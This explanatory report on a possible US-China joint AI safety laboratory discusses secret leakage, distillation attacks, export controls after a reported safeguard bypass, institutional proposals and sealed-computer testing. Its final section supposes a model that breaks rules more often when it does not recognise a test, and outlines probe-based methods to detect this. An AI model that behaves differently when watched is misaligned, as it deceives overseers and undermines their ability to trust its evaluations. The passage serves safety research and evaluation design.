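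Weaknesses in safeguards are harder to keep from a visitor, because finding them is much of the visitor's job. Anyone who knows of a weakness can exploit it until the developer fixes it, and the same attack may work on other companies' models too. Training methods can come up when a colleague explains an odd test result. Over the year, a visitor would also pick up the team's habits, which are tacit knowledge.

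### Four risks and four kinds of research

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, offer the most detailed assessment of which safety work rivals could do together. They consider four risks:

1. Joint research could advance AI everywhere, including its harmful abilities.
2. It could help a rival catch up with the leader.
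3. It could expose other national secrets. To estimate how much damage AI could do to a country's computer networks, for example, researchers may need to know how those networks work.
4. It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then rate four areas of research against these risks. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Protocols are agreed written procedures, such as rules for reporting accidents. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software. Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

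| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

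Verification suits joint research because the two sides can agree in advance on what to check. Knowing how to measure the computing a company used does not help anyone train a better model. Each side is also more likely to trust a method it helped develop. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory using only certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The limits on instruments at the Nevada test site in 1988 served a similar purpose.

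Verification still has two weak points. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips may also see its security systems, and a partner could build a hidden flaw into the checking method and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these methods in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. This would help with software, but outsiders cannot easily inspect a chip or a sealed box, as the designers of warhead detectors knew.

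Protocols get the best ratings because they mostly record what everyone already knows. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes shape international standards to suit themselves. A joint team would also discover less from protocols than from any other area, much the same trade-off IIASA's founders made for low risk when they chose harmless subjects.

The ratings are informed judgements, not measurements. Bucknall and colleagues did not try to weigh the benefits of each area, and they say their list is incomplete. It omits two large parts of safety research: training models to behave well and working out what happens inside them. A joint laboratory limited to the two safest areas could help governments check each other's promises, but it would do little to make the models safer.

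### Does safer also mean more capable?

Some critics of cooperation think that safety research cannot be separated from work that makes AI more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues accept that this is true of some techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. The model becomes less likely to give harmful answers and better at following instructions. If a joint team improved the method, each member could use the improvement in its own products, including military ones.

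Testing has the same problem. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, a tester has to get the best performance out of it. One way is to tell it to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers have since built this instruction into their products. A good test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a score to aim for.

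Bucknall and colleagues reply that the overlap depends on the subject. Rivals can work on checking a claim that both already understand, or test whether a model gives biased answers, without learning how to make the model stronger. They cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

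The precedent supports joint work on verification better than it supports joint work on the rest of safety research. A lock on a bomb does not make the bomb more powerful, but an AI model that reliably does what its owner wants is more useful for almost everything, including war. The critics are therefore largely right that safety cannot be separated from capability in research on training models to behave well.

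People who agree on every technical detail can still disagree about whether rivals should do safety research together, because the answer depends on what they think the main danger is. Helping a rival control its AI may be worth some loss of advantage if the main danger is that the AI will escape its makers' control, but the same help makes matters worse if the main danger is what the rival will deliberately do with it.

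### How far behind China is

A secret is worth less if a rival would soon discover it anyway. The Chinese models easiest to compare with American ones are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days, using an index of test scores compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so by this measure China led the United States in open-weight models.

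Other measures give a larger gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found the longest delay in cybersecurity, one of the abilities that most worry governments. Even there, open-weight models can already do serious damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about 1,000 dollars each. American laboratories would therefore gain little by hiding such abilities from Chinese visitors.

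These comparisons cover only models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This applies in both countries, so the true gap between their best models could be wider or narrower than three months.

The difference in computing power is much larger. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Smugglers may have added to China's share. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia.

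### Copying a model through its answers

Chinese companies have narrowed the gap partly by learning from American models through distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

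In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their strategy. The agencies say the Chinese government probably knows about it, and that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

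How much this copying helped is unclear. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much Chinese AI owes to distillation. The agencies are also a party to the dispute and may exaggerate, but the companies evidently thought the answers were worth a lot of trouble to get.

This kind of copying is a leak, because the owners' rules forbid it. At a joint laboratory it could instead be diversion. Suppose a team asks a model 10,000 questions, 100 times each, to see how often its safeguards fail. That makes a million exchanges, and sixteen such tests would match the number Anthropic counted. The team needs to keep the answers as scientific records, and any member could later use them to train a model of its own. Many of the answers would be refusals, which are less useful for teaching a model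 new skills, but tests of coding or reasoning would produce the kind of material the six companies wanted.

Spies also use more traditional means to get AI secrets. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology. Suspected Chinese hackers pretended to be a former White House official and an Anthropic employee to get AI policy experts' passwords, according to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026). None of these reports describes the theft of a frontier model's weights, but a company might not notice such a theft or might keep quiet about it.

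### Export controls on models and chips

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic said the order forced it to switch both models off for everyone.

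The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Officials told Anthropic that they had acted after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had built Fable 5 on Mythos 5, with safeguards to keep the public from using Mythos 5's powerful cybersecurity abilities. The company replied that the weakness was narrow and that the same technique would draw similar abilities out of other companies' public models.

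The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that exports of the models, "including deemed export", no longer needed a licence. The deemed-export rule, which covers showing technology to a foreigner, had therefore applied to the use of an AI model for eighteen days.

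A joint laboratory that relied on these models would have had to stop work overnight. Its own work could even have prompted the order, because safety researchers routinely look for ways around safeguards and report them. If researchers know that they may lose the model after reporting a flaw, and that their foreign colleagues may lose the right to use it, they have a reason to withhold their findings.

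A second set of controls covers computing power. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips could still rent time on them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop this, which took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. It also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned users.

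The rule addresses much the same worry that COMEX had about Soviet staff using supercomputers through IIASA. A joint laboratory in Singapore would probably need a licence for its chips regardless of who worked there. A laboratory in Switzerland might need one if a Chinese company contributed staff and used a large share of the computing.

### Where AI differs from the older cases

Soviet designers still needed years of work after Klaus Fuchs passed on the bomb documents, but a stolen AI model works as soon as someone loads its weights onto suitable chips. The thief needs enough of those chips, however, and with less computing power China could run fewer copies than the model's owner.

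The new owners of the crystal left in Glasgow learned almost nothing from it, and it could not help them make a better one. Having a model's weights also does not show anyone how to train the next model, but the model can help with the work by writing software, running experiments and producing answers for training its successor. A thief therefore gets part of the developer's research capacity along with the product.

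Research results also come into use much faster in AI. ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006 and expect the reactor to start operating in 2034 and to produce fusion energy about five years later, so they have plenty of time to notice what a partner is doing with the knowledge. An AI developer can try a new prompting method on the day a colleague describes it. By the time a government had reviewed a paper for sensitive content, a rival might already have used the idea or found it independently.

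AI only partly meets the Corson panel's four conditions for restricting research. It clearly meets the first, since it is developing fast and the path from research to use is short. Much of it is dual-use, and some could soon bring a military benefit. But the panel also required that the rival have no other source. Chinese open-weight models are only months behind, so most of what a safety researcher would handle doesn't meet that condition. The weights of the very best models, unpublished training methods and newly discovered weaknesses in safeguards probably still do.

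Most of these secrets belong to private companies. The Soviet ministry in charge of Apollo-Soyuz could order its engineers off military work and decide what they told the Americans. The US government can stop Anthropic from sharing a model, as it did in June, but Anthropic also has commercial reasons to keep its methods from OpenAI, Google and other American competitors. A joint laboratory would therefore have to satisfy mutually distrustful companies as well as governments.

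Nationality is also a poor guide to who already knows the secrets, because American AI companies employ many people from abroad, including from China. Kahn reports that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, expected the June order to lead many Chinese-born researchers at these companies to go home. They would take their training and working habits with them, so a control meant to protect American knowledge could export some of it.

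The newest difference is that AI models now do part of the research. Stewart describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring, and the three security agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and improve its own software. A visitor with an account on a company's best internal model could use it as a strong assistant for any project, including projects unrelated to safety.

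When Soviet climate scientists used an American Cray, their hosts could at least inspect the programs the visitors ran. A host learns less from inspecting how visitors use a general AI model, because a request to make code run faster looks the same whether the code belongs to a safety test or to a rival's training system.

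## How a jointly staffed AI safety laboratory could be arranged

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have no jointly staffed AI safety laboratory and have not announced plans for one. The closest equivalents are joint tests among friendly countries, official talks between Washington and Beijing, and collaborative research by Chinese and Western scientists.

### Joint tests without China

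The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government institutes that test AI models. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

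In 2025 Britain, Singapore and Japan led the network's third joint exercise. It tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* names every current member except the United States among the participants. The American institute, CAISI, does attend the network's meetings and promises to "advocate for U.S. interests" there, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026).

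China was not in the network at the start, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's self-described counterpart to the foreign institutes. China has still not joined the network.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks lapsed after the US administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the lapse mainly to the choice of delegates, who were diplomats and White House staff without the support of a technical institution.

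Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to try again in May 2026. The first session took place in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the presidents agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

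After the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control but does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Neither account reports that the exchange of testing methods has begun.

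A joint laboratory would also need a capable partner in each government. The Asia Society finds that in both countries the people who know how to test frontier models have little authority, while the agencies with authority lack the skill. CAISI can test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI under voluntary agreements, but it cannot stop a company from releasing a model. China has no evaluator with clear authority. So neither government could easily promise visiting researchers access to a company's model.

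### Research across the divide

International collaboration on AI research peaked between 2017 and 2021, then began to split into separate camps, according to a study of 1.4 million publications by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026). *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in the international share of machine-learning papers to less collaboration between China and the United States. A ban connected with NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, added to the strain. The organisers overturned it, but The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that Chinese scientists now worry about suddenly losing access to such events.

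Some unofficial contacts have lasted. Tsinghua University's CISS has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019. American and Chinese experts have also written a glossary that gives each country's definitions of AI terms side by side. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that such work survives political upsets because both sides can use it at home. The participants meet for a few days and then return to their own institutions, so they learn much less from one another than colleagues at Dubna or IIASA did.

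### Proposals for joint institutions

The idea of a joint laboratory is older than the current talks. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) described an "AI Safety Project" modelled on ITER and CERN, which would have its own computers and engineers and recruit leading experts from around the world. Ho and colleagues expected governments such as those of the United States and Britain to start it with AI companies and civil society groups, and other countries to join later.

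Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) went much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* and proposed a consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power.

By 2026 proposals had become more modest. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own models safer and shares some warnings and testing methods with the other. Sheehan considers binding agreements a bonus. The Asia Society expects a mixture of technical channels, political oversight and narrow agreements to develop over at least one or two years, and does not propose a joint laboratory.

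| | AI Safety Project | MAGIC | Safety in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Experts from many countries, including some from companies | Experts chosen for skill and nationality, after security checks | Each country's own |
| Location | Not specified | A neutral country, such as Singapore | Each country's own laboratories |
| Access to models | Through agreements with developers | It builds its own | No access to the other side's models |
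| Security | Limited membership, separated information, internal review | No internet connection, separate teams, monitoring of private lives, prison for leaks | Share only what adds far more to safety than to capability |

The main objection to the AI Safety Project is that its researchers could copy the models they study. Ho and colleagues reply that different kinds of research need different access. Researchers can develop tests by querying a model that stays on its owner's computers. They need a model's weights to study its inner workings, but they can often use an older, less sensitive model for this. A second objection is that the project would draw safety experts away from the companies building frontier AI. Ho and colleagues suggest letting people hold posts at both, though this would make it harder to stop them from taking secrets from one to the other.

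MAGIC's monopoly might slow safety research, because many independent teams would try more ideas than one central laboratory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the same objection to a "CERN for AI". Hausenloy and colleagues suggest up to nine coordinated laboratories as a compromise but admit that these would be harder to secure. They do not discuss whether governments would agree to the ban.

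The Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, is a poor precedent for keeping secrets from a rival state, although it has been cited as evidence that an organisation of 130,000 people can keep a secret. The Soviet Union had at least four spies at Los Alamos. Singapore is no longer an easy choice of site for the laboratory, because the United States now requires a licence to send advanced chips there.

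Sheehan's approach gives neither side a way to check what the other says. He replies that experts can tell in conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk. They can probably judge the people in the room this way, but that reveals little about what companies at home are doing. He also suggests sharing a technique if it would make a model, for example, 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. The principle is sensible, but nobody can yet measure safety that precisely.

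### Could an open institute study models that matter?

IIASA and SESAME kept no secrets, so they had none to guard. A joint AI laboratory could do the same by studying only open-weight models and publishing everything. In 2023 this would have limited it to models well behind the best. Open-weight models are now only months behind, so the laboratory could study powerful systems, including their weights, without asking any company for permission.

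The laboratory would still miss some important things. Companies may find new kinds of misbehaviour first in models they have not released, and a model's downloaded weights do not show what data and rewards shaped it. The laboratory would also depend on companies such as Moonshot continuing to publish their weights.

Publishing everything can also be dangerous. If researchers publish a way round an open-weight model's safeguards, the developer can fix the next version but not the copies people have already downloaded. In a paper for the international network, Canada's institute recommends openness about how a test works but advises withholding details about biological weapons, cyberattacks and ways round safeguards. A joint laboratory that withheld such details could lose the American export-control exemption for research that scientists are free to publish. The laboratory would do better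 to exclude these subjects from the start, even though they include some of the dangers governments most want to understand.

### An interface between two laboratories' tests

The engineers of Apollo and Soyuz agreed on the design of the docking rings and kept most details of the rest of their spacecraft to themselves. Two AI laboratories could similarly agree on a test. Each would run it in its own country, on that country's models, and send the other the scores.

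Besides the questions, the agreement would have to specify which tools a model may use, how long it may work, how many attempts it gets and what counts as success. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of completing a certain cyberattack each time it tries. A laboratory that allows one attempt would report a success rate of 10 per cent, while one that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success would report about 65 per cent.

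The international network's new guidance covers many of these details, including a model's settings, scoring rules and records of each test. Chinese laboratories can use some of the same tools without joining the network. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, to check frontier models for serious risks. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that Chinese developers had not yet systematically adopted tests for dangerous abilities.

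An agreed test would be easier to arrange than a docking ring because the engineers would not have to build matching hardware, but its results would be harder to trust. A failed docking would have been obvious, whereas a laboratory could report a false score. Even honest laboratories could get different results, because a skilled tester often gets more out of a model than a beginner using the same instructions. Exchanging a few staff would help, since they could learn the skill by working together on a public model.

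### Taking researchers off capability work

For Apollo-Soyuz, the Soviet ministry took engineers off missile work while they were dealing with Americans. An AI company could likewise bar its staff from working on more powerful models while they are at the joint laboratory. As in the Soviet case, this would protect only secrets the staff had not already learned.

To limit diversion, the bar would also have to continue after visitors went home. MAGIC would include such a rule in its contracts, but Hausenloy and colleagues do not say how long it should last. The gap of about three to seven months between open-weight and closed models is a rough guide. If a visitor learns an unpublished training method in June, rivals may well have matched its results by the following January without the visitor's help. A one-year bar would cover many specific secrets. It would not cover research habits, which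 stay useful much longer, and some secrets may last longer than these gaps suggest.

A rule barring researchers from work on the newest models for a year after they leave the laboratory would be hard to enforce and would keep many of the best people from joining. A researcher who spent two years at the laboratory would miss three years of work on those models. California law makes most contracts of this kind void, and many leading American AI companies are based there. Only China could enforce the rule on a researcher who had returned to Beijing, and the Chinese government might itself want the knowledge.

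Safety and capability work overlap, which would also cause disputes. A researcher who goes home to make a model follow instructions more reliably could honestly call the job safety work, though it also makes the model more capable. Soviet engineers knew whether they were working on a missile, so their ministry had an easier task.

### A sealed computer as an information barrier

Some chips support confidential computing, which keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory and produces a signed statement of which program is running. In principle, this could do for AI what an information barrier does for warheads. An American company would load a model's weights into the machine, and Chinese researchers would load a test they had written. Both sides would inspect the software that connects the model to the test. The machine would release only the agreed result, such as whether the model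 passed.

Having the machine report only a pass or a fail would limit what the visitors could take home. If they instead put 10,000 questions to a model and kept answers of 500 words each, they would leave with five million words that they could use to train another model. As with the warhead detector, the two sides would also have to limit repeated tests.

Rivals have not publicly shown that this works for a frontier model, and several problems remain:

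- People with physical access to the machine might break the protection. Security researchers have extracted secret keys from several makers' chips this way.
- A frontier model may need many chips at once, so the barrier must protect all of them and the connections between them.
- The signed statement is only as trustworthy as the chip's maker. If the maker is American, China has to trust a rival's electronics, much as an inspector does when the owner of a warhead supplies the detector.
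- The company could load a better-behaved model than the one it sells or uses itself.

The company could ease the last problem by publishing a fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from its weights that changes if anyone alters them. The visitors could confirm that the model in the machine matches the fingerprint, but not that the company uses the same model everywhere else.

Even a perfect barrier would hinder research, because it would hide the strange answers that researchers often need to read and follow up with unplanned questions.

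### Does the model deceive its testers?

The choice of access matters a great deal. An American and a Chinese team might want to find out whether a model deceives testers by behaving better when it recognises a test.

The teams write 1,000 office tasks that the model could finish faster by breaking a rule. Each task has two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one that looks like ordinary work. Suppose the model breaks the rule in 2 per cent of the obvious tests and 9 per cent of the ordinary-looking ones. With 1,000 tasks, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about two percentage points. The model is evidently responding to some difference between the versions, but the teams have not yet shown that it recognised the test.

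The teams could do this study with three levels of access:

| Access | How they work | What each side learns | What someone could misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods only | Each team tests its own country's models at home and reports the scores | How the other team designs tests, and how its models behave if the scores are honest | A developer could train a model to pass the published tasks without making it more honest |
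| Questions to a hosted model | Visitors send tasks to a model on its owner's computers and read the answers | Visitors see how the model behaves; the owner sees what the visitors test for | Visitors could train another model on the answers or exploit weaknesses; the owner could swap in a better-behaved model |
| Weights | Visitors study and change the model's inner workings | Visitors learn how the model is built and what happens inside it during a test; the owner learns how they found out | Visitors could copy the model or remove its safeguards |

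If the teams shared only published methods, they could start at once and would not need a shared building. They would learn how to run better tests but have little reason to believe a surprisingly good score reported by the other side.

With a hosted model, the visitors could see the answers themselves. If they ran both versions of each task 20 times, they would collect 40,000 answers. That is 0.25 per cent of the exchanges Anthropic counted when it complained of distillation, so one study of this size would give someone trying to copy the model fairly little. The owner could reduce the risk further by keeping the answers on its own computers and letting visitors take home only their notes and totals. To make it harder for the owner to swap in a different model, the visitors could send some tasks through ordinary customer accounts, if the owner agreed in advance.

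With the weights, the teams could look for the cause. They could train a small program, called a probe, to recognise the pattern of activity inside the model when it detects a test. Then they could suppress that pattern and repeat the obvious tests. If the model now broke the rule in 9 per cent of them instead of 2, it had probably followed the rule earlier because it detected the test. This evidence would be imperfect, because the probe might have picked up a related pattern, such as one for formal language.

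The teams could do this last study on an open-weight model without exposing anyone's secret weights. They would publish the method, and an American company could try it on its newest closed model. But a probe works on the internal activity of one particular model, so the company would have to train a new probe itself. Although the Chinese team would have helped invent the method, it would have to take the company's word for the result.
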